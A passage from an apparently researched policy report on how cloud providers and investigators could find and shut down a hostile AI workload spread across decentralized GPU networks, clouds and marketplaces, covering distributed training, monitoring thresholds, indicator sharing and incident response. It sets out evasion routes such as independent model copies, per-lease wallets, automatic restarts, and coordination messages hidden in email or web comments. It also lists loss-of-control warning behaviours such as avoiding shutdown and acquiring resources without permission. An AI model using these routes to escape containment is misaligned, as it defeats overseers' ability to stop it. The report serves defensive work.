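Other businesses may stand between the user and the wallet. Index.vn reports that Akash's founder, Greg Osuri, has said some people use the network without realising it. One route is AkashML, a hosted-model service that runs on Akash. Javed (2026) writes in *Q1 2026 Report* that AkashML was processing 1.7 billion tokens a day through OpenRouter, which passes requests to many model providers. A prompt can therefore travel from an app to OpenRouter, then to AkashML, and then to a host that has no direct dealings with the user.

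io.net also offers tokens and uses GPUs in many countries, but it works more like an ordinary company. According to Own Your Mind, a critical review site, io.net's own servers schedule jobs, set up clusters and verify machines. In its *Privacy Policy*, io.net says it collects personal information to provide its services. Investigators could approach it much as they would approach Vast.ai.

### How much capacity these networks have

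Akash had 249 GPUs, 119 of them in use, at 61 active providers in June 2026, according to indiebuidl's *Akash Network AKT* (2026), which took the figures from Akash's own systems. Akash Network had reported more than 1,000 GPUs deployed during 2025. The difference may partly reflect contracts that ended. Polkachu published a proposal to use the network's community fund to extend contracts for high-end GPUs and prevent a drop in capacity. According to the proposal, Overclock Labs, the company behind Akash, had brought in more than 1,100 such GPUs through incentive programmes.

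The figures for io.net are much larger but less reliable. CoinClear, which reviews cryptocurrency projects, found that io.net had reported from 20,000 to more than 500,000 GPUs. CoinClear estimated that 20,000 to 40,000 were real and working, many of them consumer models.

Large clouds rarely publish how many GPUs they own, but a single AWS cluster can contain tens of thousands. Tencent's deal in Japan covered about 60 times as many GPUs as all of Akash had in June.

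Akash's small size makes it easier to search. If the attacker is running GLM-5.2 there, investigators could contact all 61 providers and ask which of them have eight H200s on lease. The model is unlikely to be running on home computers, because holding even the compressed version would take 31 RTX 4090s, powerful gaming cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each. But an agent program that sends its prompts to a model elsewhere needs no GPU, so it could run at almost any of the 61 providers.

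### Whether a decentralized network is beyond reach

Reflexivity Research's *Akash Network Overview* describes the network as "censorship-resistant". This is partly true of the network, but each job runs on a machine that somebody owns. The owner or the operator of the data centre that houses the machine can disconnect it.

The host can also close the lease on the ledger. It has to give one of four reason codes: technical instability, planned decommissioning, missing manifest or unspecified. There is no code for misuse, so other hosts can't tell from the ledger that this one closed the lease because of an attack.

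Since June 2026, a renter has been able to demand notice before a host closes a lease. Akash Network's *Resource Reclamation* sets the notice at between one hour and 30 days. Suppose an attacker's lease requires 24 hours, and the host discovers the attack and gives notice at nine on Monday morning. The ledger will reject any attempt to close the lease before nine on Tuesday. The notice also appears on the ledger, so the attacker has a day to move. But the rule applies only to the lease, so the host can still unplug the network cable on Monday. It would be safer to disconnect the machine before giving notice.

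Home machines depend more heavily on one company, Overclock Labs. Akash Network's *Terms of Service* (2026) for Homenode, a programme for owners of gaming cards, require each owner to give the company a name, an email address and a wallet address. Investigators could therefore ask Overclock Labs who owns a home machine, though they might still not know who is renting it. The company can also close an owner's account and remove the machine from the programme.

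Closing a website or a card payment route would inconvenience many renters but wouldn't stop a determined one, who can create leases with a command-line program and pay from their own wallet. A lease ends immediately if the money set aside for it runs out, but investigators probably can't force this without control of the wallet.

A job can also restart somewhere else. Javed argues that a network of home machines is resilient because machines in Seoul and Frankfurt keep running if a data centre in the Middle East is hit. That protects the network's capacity, but a particular job survives only if someone has placed a copy elsewhere or starts a new one. AkashGuard, an entry in a February 2026 programming contest, automates the restart. It checks services every 30 seconds and uses a language model to diagnose failures. If its confidence exceeds 70 per cent, it closes the failed deployment, accepts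 a new host's bid and waits for the replacement to start. Its developers designed it for reliability, but an attacker could use a similar program to recover within minutes of losing a host.

Investigators who know the attacker's wallet can look for the replacement on the public ledger. In this respect, Akash is easier to search than AWS, whose account records are private. But the attacker can use a different wallet for each lease. The ledger would still list all the attacker's leases among everyone else's, and each host would know only about the leases on its own machines. If the attacker also rents a relay from AWS, neither the ledger nor AWS's account records would connect that relay to the machines on Akash.

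## One AI system spread over many providers and sites

An operator who can rent machines from AWS, a marketplace and Akash can run one AI system on all three. How hard it is to stop the whole system depends largely on what the machines need from one another.

| Arrangement | What passes between sites | What happens when one provider stops its part |
|---|---|---|
| A job that moves from provider to provider | A saved copy of the work, once per move | Work stops until the operator restarts it elsewhere |
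| One training run on several sites at once | Updates to the model, again and again | The other sites can usually continue |
| Independent copies of a finished model | Nothing, once each copy has its files | The other copies carry on as before |

Compute structuring means splitting or reshaping a job so that no single part attracts attention. Most research on it, like the research on workload classification, concerns training. The bank's attacker runs GLM-5.2 as published, so there is no training to hide. But the research still shows what traces a system spread over many sites leaves, and why independent copies leave so few.

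### How much data a training run has to move

When several sites train one model in the ordinary way, each holds a full copy and exchanges gradients with the others after every step, as the chips in a single cluster do. For a model with 10 billion parameters at two bytes each, one exchange sends

10 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes = 20 GB = 160 gigabits

If a step takes ten seconds, the connection has to carry 16 gigabits a second. That is normal inside a data centre, but it is about 280 times the average upload speed of an American home connection, which Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, gives as 57 megabits a second. If the sites exchange updates only once every 500 steps, they need

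160 gigabits ÷ (500 × 10 seconds) = 32 megabits a second

The usual way of combining updates sends roughly twice as much data over each link, but an ordinary business line can carry even 64 megabits a second.

Sites can't simply skip 499 exchanges out of 500, because their copies of the model would drift apart. DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, deals with the drift. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes the basic method:

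1. All *M* sites start with the same weights, *θ*.
2. Each site trains alone for a fixed number of steps on its own data and arrives at different weights, *θₘ*.
3. The sites share the differences between their old and new weights, and average them: Δ = (1/*M*) × Σ (*θ* − *θₘ*).
4. They treat Δ as if it were a gradient and use it to update the shared weights. The update also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, which gives much better models than plain averaging.
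5. Every site continues from the new shared weights.

In the newer version, a central program called the syncer collects updates from the sites. It waits only for a minimum number of them, and a site that drops out can catch up later. The Google team simulated 2.4 million chips that failed at random. The chips did useful work 40 per cent of the time when they were all in one group, even if the group could continue without its failed chips, and 80 per cent of the time when they were split into eight separate groups. The team designed this to protect training from hardware failures, but a provider that disconnects one site has much the same effect as a failure.

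### The largest runs over the internet

Several groups have now trained language models on machines in different places.

| Run | Parameters | Text, in tokens | Participants | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 machines with 8 H100s each | 82% of the time spent computing |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20 at once, at least 70 in all | 94.5% of the time spent computing |
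| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs | 63% of the output per unit of computing power of an H100 cluster |

The efficiency figures aren't directly comparable, since a machine can compute constantly and still make slow progress. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Google has also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, and that on standard tests the model matched one from a single data centre.

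Rahman calls Covenant-72B the largest published run based on DiLoCo. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Covenant-72B* how the participants, who typically had eight B200 GPUs each, trained the model over ordinary internet connections. The participants trained for 20 minutes, then exchanged updates for an average of 70 seconds. From each block of 4,096 values they sent only the 64 largest, using two bits for each value and 12 for its position. They added the remainder to the next update, so the information was delayed rather than lost. This reduced each update from 16 bits per parameter to about 0.22, a 73-fold reduction. Because the participants also exchanged updates only every 30 steps, they sent about 2,200 times less data than they would have by exchanging full 16-bit updates at every step.

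The finished model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6 per cent for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally on nearly twice as much text. This is good evidence that the method works at that size, but not that it can produce a leading model, because Llama 2 dates from 2023. Rahman estimates that the training run took 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about 1/200 of the 10²⁶ threshold in California's law on frontier AI.

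In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) divided Pluralis-8B into seven stages and gave each machine only one. An investigator who seized one machine would get only a few layers, which may be too few to fingerprint the model. Stopping machines one by one would achieve little, since machines joined the run 669 times and left 607 times in 40 days.

Both runs still had central points. A single program admitted newcomers to Pluralis-8B, and the Covenant-72B participants exchanged their updates through storage at Cloudflare. Investigators could probably disrupt such a run faster by targeting those points than by tracking down every GPU. But shutting off Covenant-72B's storage would still have left up to 20 participants each with a complete copy of the partly trained model. A secret run could also use several storage companies and switch between them.

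### Adding the pieces together

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that cloud providers could detect a large training run even if a developer splits it up. Their argument rests on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten providers can host the training of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time.
- Providers can record each job's hardware, duration, network traffic and similar measurements without reading the customer's data.
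- Providers know who their customers are.
- Providers report large jobs to one another or to a central body, under customer identifiers if not names.
- A developer wants to finish within about 18 months. Forcing the run to take three years or more counts as success, because the model would be out of date.

The proposal has two algorithms. One sorts jobs using thresholds for total computation, computation per second, and the speed of the connections between machines. It classifies a job as training if the job exceeds all three thresholds or the customer declares it to be training, and as "potentially training" if it exceeds one or two. Seferis and Fist suggest setting the threshold for total computation at 10²⁴ operations, a hundred times below the reporting threshold of 10²⁶ in the revoked US executive order, so that the pieces of a divided training run still attract attention.

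The other algorithm adds up each customer's suspicious jobs. Suppose a developer trains a model at provider A from January to March, moves the saved weights to provider B and trains there until June, then finishes at provider C in September. Each stage uses 4 × 10²⁵ operations. No provider runs a job above 10²⁶ operations, but the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, so the algorithm flags the customer for inspection. It doesn't require evidence that the weights moved, so it would also flag a customer who ran three unrelated jobs of that size. Seferis and Fist accept such false alarms because they expect few customers to be able to afford frontier training.

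The algorithm adds together jobs that run at the same time only if they exchange more than a certain amount of data. Seferis and Fist argue that training a frontier model would still produce visible traffic even after a thousandfold reduction. The exchanges would also come at regular intervals, and a training job normally has little reason to send data outside its data centre. Seferis and Fist say the method fails in one case, when training needs almost no communication. A developer might, for example, train the specialised parts of a model separately and combine them at the end.

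Disguise can't defeat the thresholds, in their view, because a developer can add fake activity to a job but can't remove the computation it needs. That seems right for a job that stays whole. Dividing it among many small machines does reduce what each provider sees, and Covenant-72B shows by how much. Rahman lists a peak speed for Nvidia's GB200 racks that works out at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip. Eight such chips would need

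10²⁴ ÷ (8 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 5.6 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 21 months

to reach the threshold for total computation, even at full speed. If the limit on computation per second is low enough to make a run of 10²⁶ operations last three years, as Seferis and Fist suggest, it comes to about 10¹⁸. The eight chips reach less than 2 per cent of that. A single machine has no fast links to other machines either. The sorting algorithm would therefore label a typical Covenant-72B participant "non-training", and the adding algorithm would never consider it.

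Lower thresholds would catch such participants, but also many ordinary customers. Seferis and Fist expected each piece of a frontier training run to be a large share of the whole, so the pieces would still be easy to spot. Their evidence on decentralised training ends in 2024, with models of up to a billion parameters trained on four servers.

### The five assumptions in 2026

The assumption about fewer than ten providers looks weakest at the lower threshold. In August, a project called Marin began training a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of which are active for any one token. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a plan for about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations over three months on 11 racks of 72 Nvidia GPUs each. The total of 792 GPUs is about a third of what INF Tech used through an Indonesian data centre. Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B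 launch note* (2026) reports that the team has only ten full-time staff. The 10²⁴ threshold would flag this run, even though the team already publishes its data, settings and results online for anyone to follow as training proceeds.

A run of 10²⁶ operations at Marin's pace would need about 29,000 such GPUs for three months. Far fewer companies can supply that many, but there may still be more than ten. The Japanese cloud company that rents 15,000 B200s to Tencent could complete the run in about six months. Copenhagen Economics (2025) found many providers of computing for generative AI, including several newcomers whose revenue was more than doubling each year. Seferis and Fist say the exact number of companies doesn't matter. That is true for the arithmetic, but the number matters more for cooperation, because ten companies can agree on a reporting format much more easily than a hundred.

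Providers record most of the measurements the method needs. The sorting algorithm uses a theoretical figure for total computation, which providers can calculate from the hardware and rental time even when confidential computing hides a GPU's readings. Finding out which jobs exchange data is harder. The Covenant-72B participants did not have to connect to one another, and each participant's provider would have seen only transfers to and from Cloudflare, which many other customers also use.

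The method also depends on knowing that jobs at different providers belong to the same customer. Seferis and Fist write that cloud companies must already verify identities. But CNAS (2026) says US providers have no binding duty to do so or to share the information with the government, and November's licensing rule does little to change that. If the developer in the earlier example had used three shell companies, the algorithm would have found three customers with 4 × 10²⁵ operations each and would not have combined them. A run like Covenant-72B has dozens of genuinely separate customers, so even with perfect identity checks the algorithm wouldn't total the run's operations.

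Shared reporting is the assumption furthest from reality. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that it was only partly in place and that several governments would have to cooperate. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* describes how Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia chips through AWS. The case became known only because Reuters journalists read Chinese procurement documents. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. Companies in several countries, under different regulators, may therefore hold the relevant records.

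The time limit holds up best. A developer who trains for too long will lose to a rival who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money. Rahman uses a formula for the longest sensible run:

*T* = 1 ÷ (*g*_hardware + *g*_software + *g*_spending)

Each *g* is a yearly growth rate, expressed as a natural logarithm. If chip performance per dollar improves 1.37-fold a year, training methods improve threefold and spending grows 3.5-fold, *T* is about four and a half months. If a treaty slowed all three, as some researchers propose, *T* would rise to about two years, which is longer than Seferis and Fist's 18 months but within the three years they want to rule out.

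Their conclusion is therefore reasonable as a claim about what is technically possible for large pieces of a run that belong to one known customer, but it doesn't describe what providers could do today.

### Training below every monitoring threshold

Rahman, who also co-wrote the study of nine GPU counters, examines how far a determined developer could get using sites too small to require registration. He tests this against a proposed international agreement that would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and require owners to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. In his scenario, the developer buys hardware, keeps every site below the registration limit, connects the sites at 100 megabits a second and trains for up to two years.

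Rahman's model multiplies the raw computation by several efficiency factors. Exchanging updates less often costs 2 to 10 per cent. Compressing them costs about 1 per cent, a figure based on Covenant-72B. Averaging the work of many copies costs far more, with between 10 and 85 per cent of the computation wasted, depending on the number of copies and the size of the model. The cheapest set-ups were these:

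| Training computation reached | Sites | Hardware cost | Computation for an equally good model in one place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (the proposed agreement's limit) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ (the EU AI Act's threshold) | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ (California's threshold) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The last column differs from the first mainly because small sites can't hold a very large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one on more text than is efficient. At the highest level, the developer would spend $3.8 billion on a model that someone with a single large cluster could match with a fifth of the computation.

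The two-site result seems fairly secure, since it goes little beyond what existing experiments have shown. The 4,706-site result is much more speculative, because Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, then extrapolated them to up to 250 times more copies. Rahman also assumes that the developer has tens of trillions of tokens of good, unrepeated text.

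Rahman disagrees with Seferis and Fist about network traffic. Rahman rates monitoring by internet providers as almost useless because a site needs less than 40 megabits a second and can vary the timing, add pauses and use relays. A cloud provider is in a better position than an internet provider because it can compare a machine's traffic with its power draw and see, for example, whether eight GPUs pause whenever a large upload begins. A developer who rents machines would have to hide the patterns in both traffic and power draw, while one who owns them has to hide only the traffic.

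The countermeasures that Rahman prefers are mostly ways of finding hardware and people:

- A chip registry, ideally with chips that can prove their location, would be highly effective against private developers and moderately effective against governments. Most existing chips can't do this.
- Rewards for whistleblowers would work well against private developers but poorly against governments.
- A limit on memory as well as speed would close a loophole. Fifty older A100 chips are about as fast as 16 H100s but have three times the memory, so they can hold a larger model. A limit of 1,280 GB per unregistered site would raise the cost of a 10²⁵ run by roughly half.
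- Inspections at short notice would be moderately effective against both. Inspectors should visit suspected sites at the same time, because training can continue after losing one.

Capping internet speeds would also hinder private developers, but Rahman rejects it because it would burden everyone else.

*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, a paper from MIRI, the research institute where Rahman works, argues that a secret network would need tens of thousands of sites and that some technician would surely report it. This is persuasive for a network of that size, but much less so for Rahman's 34 sites, which a small and loyal team could maintain. It hardly applies to rented machines, because the provider's technicians maintain them without knowing what customers run on them.

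### Copies that never communicate

Copies of a trained model don't have to exchange data with each other. Suppose the bank's attacker runs GLM-5.2 at 20 providers. Sending the 743 gigabytes of weights to a new machine takes about an hour and 40 minutes at one gigabit a second, and the machine can then serve users or run an agent for months. If every copy downloads the published files from a public model library, no data passes between the attacker's machines.

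Seferis and Fist don't discuss this case, but it fully meets their condition for failure. Their algorithm adds up simultaneous jobs only if they exchange data, and each copy is far too small to attract attention on its own. The copies also don't need a syncer or a gatekeeper that investigators could shut down. If the agents do coordinate, they can use text. A thousand-word message is about six kilobytes, roughly one three-millionth the size of one uncompressed exchange for the 10-billion-parameter model. An operator could hide such a message in an email or a comment on a public website.

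Stopping most of a training run usually makes it too slow to be useful. Stopping most of the copies leaves a working system, and any survivor can start new ones. If investigators have the same chance *q* of finding each of *n* copies, and the searches are independent, then

chance of finding all of them = *qⁿ*

If a system runs as 20 copies and providers have a 95 per cent chance of finding each one, they would find all 20 only 36 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent sure of finding them all, they would need a 99.7 per cent chance for each copy. No published method for recognising a model comes close to that accuracy across providers that can't read their customers' memory.

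Investigators have to rely on what the copies happen to share, such as a payment method, a login key or a private machine image. If the weights are secret, the copies must have come from a private source, and the company that stores the original files may be able to list the addresses that downloaded them. Even if the customer never turned on download logging, the storage company's traffic measurements might show 20 transfers of 743 gigabytes.

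Investigators also need some idea of how many copies they haven't found. They could borrow a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose a search by payment details finds 12 copies, a separate search by machine image finds ten, and six copies appear in both. The estimated total is

12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

The two searches found 16 different copies, so about four are probably still running. The estimate assumes that every copy is equally easy to find and that the searches are independent. A careful operator would break both assumptions by giving some copies their own payment method and image. Those copies would escape both searches, and the estimate would be too low.

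## Sharing indicators between providers

If the attacker runs 20 copies of GLM-5.2 at 20 providers, the provider that finds the first copy could send the others indicators, which are traces of a workload that they can search for in their own records. Some indicators become outdated within minutes and others expose innocent people, so the provider has to choose which ones to send.

### What is worth sending

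| Indicator | How long it stays useful | What it reveals about innocent customers |
|---|---|---|
| Internet address | Seconds for a container, months for a rented server | Little, but the next holder of the address may get the blame |
| Hash of a program or container image | Until the operator rebuilds the file | Almost nothing, unless many customers use the same file |
| Login key | Until the operator replaces it, often months | Little, if providers share only the public half |
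| Payment details | Until the card or account closes, often years | A name, possibly that of someone whose card a thief stole |
| Identity document or company owner | Years | The most, including home addresses and business partners |
| Behaviour, such as a habitual sequence of commands | As long as the operator works the same way | Nothing directly, but honest customers may behave alike |

The lifetimes are rough estimates. In general, the details that last longest also reveal the most about people, but login keys are an exception. An operator usually logs in to a rented machine with a pair of keys, a secret one and a public one stored on the machine. The provider often has the public key because the customer submitted it when ordering the machine. Other providers can search for that key, but nobody can use it to log in. Passwords and API keys have no public part that is safe to share, so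 a provider should report a stolen one only to the company that can cancel it.

Behaviour is hard for an operator to change. In the mining campaign that AWS described, the thieves tested their permissions with dry-run requests before starting any machines, and they could have kept doing so even if they changed addresses repeatedly. Bianco's *Pyramid of Pain* (2013), which many security analysts use, ranks indicators by how hard they are for an attacker to change, with file hashes at the bottom and behaviour at the top.

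Analysts who study the loss of control over AI also use the word "indicator", but for something broader. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, apply a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. Their report for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, lists seven warning behaviours:

- scheming
- manipulating people
- deceiving people
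- avoiding shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
- pursuing the wrong goal in unfamiliar situations
- drifting away from intended behaviour over time

The report also defines five warning levels above normal operation. At level 1, these behaviours appear only in research. At level 2, isolated incidents occur in real use, and at level 3 there is a consistent pattern across several deployments. Level 4 involves widespread incidents and measurable harm. At level 5, people can no longer correct the system and have few ways to contain large-scale harm.

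A cloud provider could look for an AI system acquiring resources, because the system has to open accounts, start machines or obtain credentials to do so. Most of the other behaviours show up in what a model writes or how it reasons, which the provider usually can't read. The levels describe the general situation and can't identify a machine, but providers could still use them to agree in advance how much to share. For example, they could share program hashes at level 2 but customers' identities only at level 4 or above.

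### How security teams exchange indicators

Most automated sharing uses a format called STIX. To report the attacker's relay, the bank's provider would enter the address and the time from which the indicator is valid. It can also add an expiry time, a confidence score from 0 to 100 and limits on who may see the entry. Other companies' software fetches new entries through a companion protocol, TAXII, and can start searching for the address within seconds, but neither standard checks whether an entry is true.

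Security teams that know one another often share indicators by phone or message. This is quick, and they can mention suspicions that they wouldn't put in a database. But 20 providers would need 190 relationships for every pair to be in contact. Sector sharing centres reduce this to one connection per member. Each centre serves a particular industry, as FS-ISAC does for finance, so a bank and its cloud provider may belong to different centres.

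The US Department of Homeland Security also runs a hub, Automated Indicator Sharing. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that participants sign an agreement and connect a server to the hub, which then sends them indicators automatically. Most of these come from government agencies. According to the law firm Wiley's *CISA 2015 Reauthorization*, sharing with the department has dropped to an all-time low. Companies worried about liability, got little back from the government and received too much low-value information. The department's inspector general found in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through the hub fell by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022.

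### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Before 2015, company lawyers often advised against sharing because it might lead to lawsuits or antitrust claims. According to Lawfare, cloud providers were among the companies with this worry, which held back sharing even where the risk may not have been real.

The Act lets companies share information about cyberthreats with one another and with the government. It protects them from liability and antitrust claims for doing so, provided they remove personal information that isn't needed to describe the threat. It also limits how regulators can use information shared with the federal government against the companies that shared it, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains.

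These protections have become unreliable. The Act first expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since let it lapse and renewed it for short periods. According to Mondaq, the renewal President Trump signed on 3 February 2026 applied retroactively. In September, a stopgap funding bill moved the next expiry to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

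Starks (2026) reported in November, in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, that the House version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act for ten years but the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, won't support a long extension without new limits on the US cybersecurity agency, whose past work he considers a threat to free speech. Administration officials want a simple extension, and 35 business groups have asked for ten years.

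Renewing the Act would leave two gaps. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act doesn't deal specifically with AI. A warning that an AI system has rented eight GPUs under a false name, but hasn't yet attacked anyone, may not count as information about a cyberthreat, as an address used to attack the bank plainly would. The Act also states that nothing in it permits competitors to exchange customer lists, which providers would need to compare to find one operator's accounts.

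### Sharing bodies for AI

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry organisation whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes what it covers:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (ways to get around a model's safeguards)
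- threats to models, including likely attackers and cyberthreat indicators
- dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or a model's ability to act autonomously

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information shared through it only for safety and security. They have exchanged vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that three members also use the Forum to detect distillation.

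The Forum's threat category covers attacks on AI models, so indicators of the AI workload attacking the bank would fall outside it. Three of the Forum's six members run the largest clouds, but smaller GPU clouds and marketplaces aren't members. The Forum plans to try sharing with other companies, starting with AI developers.

In July 2026, the White House set up another group that brings AI developers together with essential services such as banks and hospitals, but its subject is software vulnerabilities that AI systems discover, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

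The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange comes closer to what the bank needs. Muncaster (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that more than 120 technology organisations in the Open Secure AI Alliance announced it in August. The alliance joined the Linux Foundation in September (Linux Foundation, 2026). Members would confidentially report AI security incidents and near misses, notify affected organisations quickly and perhaps publish detection rules. Jacob Krell, a security specialist whom Muncaster quotes, supports the exchange but points out that failures by AI agents often leave "no signature to match". The exchange may therefore be more useful for showing companies what to watch for than for finding a particular system.

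No body whose main task is to exchange indicators of AI workloads between cloud providers appears to be operating in late 2026.

### How much threat feeds overlap, and how late they are

*A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared the indicators sold by two leading security companies. For the 22 groups of attackers that both companies claimed to track, only 2.5 to 4 per cent of the indicators, on average, appeared in both feeds. Those shared indicators reached one company's feed about a month after the other's. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2019) examined 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight of file hashes, and also found little overlap.

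Low overlap is partly a reason to share, since each company seems to know things the other doesn't. It also suggests that even two good feeds together miss a great deal. If the attacker's 20 copies left traces as scattered as these, a provider relying on one feed would probably miss most of them.

A month's delay matters more for some indicators than for others. If half of all the addresses in a feed change hands every *h* days, then after a delay of *d* days

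share still valid = 2^(−*d*/*h*)

With a half-life of two weeks, about 99.8 per cent of addresses are still valid after an hour and 23 per cent after 30 days. The address of a container that lasts 90 seconds is useless for blocking after either delay. A provider that has kept its old records can still use a late indicator to search them.

### What hash-sharing does well

Internet companies already share hashes on a large scale to find forbidden images and videos. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009, finds known images of child abuse. It uses a perceptual hash, which changes only slightly when somebody resizes or recompresses a picture. In 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a similar shared database for terrorist images and videos. A company that removes a video can add the video's hash to the database. The others compare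 new uploads with that hash and decide under their own rules what to do about a match.

After a gunman livestreamed the murder of worshippers in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video in 24 hours. Automatic matching blocked 1.2 million of them during upload, but about 300,000 got onto the site. People had cropped the video or filmed it from a screen, so Facebook added more than 800 visually distinct versions to the shared database.

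That was a favourable case for hashes. A copy of the video has to look like the original to be worth watching, so a perceptual hash can recognise it. An AI agent's operator can alter or replace its files as long as the agent still works, and the agent's notes change with every step. The companies also wanted to remove every copy of the video they found, whereas most copies of GLM-5.2 are harmless. Exact hashes are best suited to secret weights that somebody has stolen but not altered, or to an unusual agent program.

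### Comparing accounts without revealing them

Suppose provider A has linked three payment cards to the attack and wants to know whether provider B has customers who use them. A doesn't want to reveal the cards, since two may belong to innocent people, and B doesn't want to reveal its customers. Exchanging hashes of the card numbers wouldn't protect anyone. Someone who knows the eight digits that identify a card's issuer would have only ten million numbers to try, because the final check digit can be calculated from the others.

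Private set intersection lets two parties find the entries that appear on both their lists without disclosing the rest. One version uses the same mathematics as the Diffie-Hellman exchange in confidential computing. The providers first use a public rule to turn each card into a number. Say A's cards become 2, 3 and 13, and B's become 3 and 6. A chooses 3 as its secret power, and B chooses 5. After each calculation, they divide the result by 23 and keep only the remainder.

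1. A raises its numbers to the power 3 and sends B the results: 8, 4 and 12.
2. B raises those to the power 5 and returns them in the same order: 16, 12 and 18.
3. B raises its own numbers to the power 5 and sends A the results: 13 and 2.
4. A raises those to the power 3 and gets 12 and 8.

Only 12 appears in both final lists, so A's second card also belongs to a customer of B. As in the Diffie-Hellman exchange, the order of the powers doesn't matter.

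B learns that A asked about three cards, but not which ones. Real systems use numbers so large that neither side can work out the other's secret. The two security teams can then discuss the one matching account.

The method finds only exact matches, so it would miss an operator who uses a different card at each provider. A dishonest participant could also fill its list with guesses to discover a rival's customers. To make this harder, providers could limit each query to, say, 100 entries and log every query. They should compare only accounts already under suspicion. Matching two complete customer lists would mostly turn up honest businesses that use both clouds, and might count as an exchange of customer lists, which the 2015 Act doesn't protect.

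### Whether to build a standing exchange

An operator who loses one provider can restart at another within minutes, much faster than complaints are usually handled. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026) describes distillation campaigns that automatically switched routes when a company blocked one. The three US agencies recommend comparing activity across AI companies, cloud platforms and the services that resell access. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues for a permanent centre to combine information about AI threats. A standing exchange would have its contacts, formats and legal agreements ready before an emergency, which is a strong reason to build one early.

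Privacy law complicates sharing but probably doesn't prevent it. EU law treats many internet addresses as personal data, though it recognises network security as a legitimate reason to process them. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally lets a provider share customer records, excluding the content of messages, with another company, but restricts sharing them with the government. If the 2015 Act lapsed, an exchange between companies might therefore be easier to defend in court than a government hub. Competition law is more of a concern if members agree to act together. The 2015 Act doesn't permit boycotts, and a small company could lose its business if all the large clouds refused to serve it because of a mistaken indicator.

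Sharing also spreads mistakes. In the earlier example, a clock error led the bank's provider to a university. If that provider shared the university's address and five others copied it into their own lists, a seventh might mistake the six listings for independent reports. An attacker could exploit this by falsely reporting a hospital's address, hoping that providers would disconnect it automatically. Every entry should therefore include its original source and an expiry time, and recipients should treat it as a reason to investigate, not as proof. An exchange with hundreds of members may also leak, and an AI agent that could read its entries would know which keys and addresses to abandon.

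Distrust between states may be the hardest problem. In their advisory, the US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of distillation, including Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, and Alibaba, which runs a large cloud. If one of the attacker's copies were on Alibaba's machines, an American provider would have to send indicators to a company that the US government had publicly accused. Technical associations have also divided along political lines. In 2022, FIRST, the global association of incident response teams, suspended its Russian and Belarusian members. Addresses and program hashes from a specific attack would be the easiest indicators to exchange despite this distrust, because they reveal little about either side's customers.

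## Isolating a workload and preserving the evidence

Suppose the provider has traced the bank's attacker to the design studio's eight-GPU machine, and the studio says it didn't start the agent running there. The agent's notes, its stolen passwords and the only log of the attack are in the machine's memory. Responders have to stop the attack without losing this evidence.

Cloud companies publish instructions, mostly for customers, on isolating a workload and preserving the evidence. The steps are similar, but their order varies. AWS's *Incident response and forensics*, a guide to containers, describes cutting the network before copying memory. Kauffman and Jakubowski, in *Automate incident response and forensics*, describe another AWS procedure that copies memory and disks before isolating the machine. The order below is meant for an attack that is still going on.

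| Step | What goes wrong if it comes too early | What goes wrong if it comes too late |
|---|---|---|
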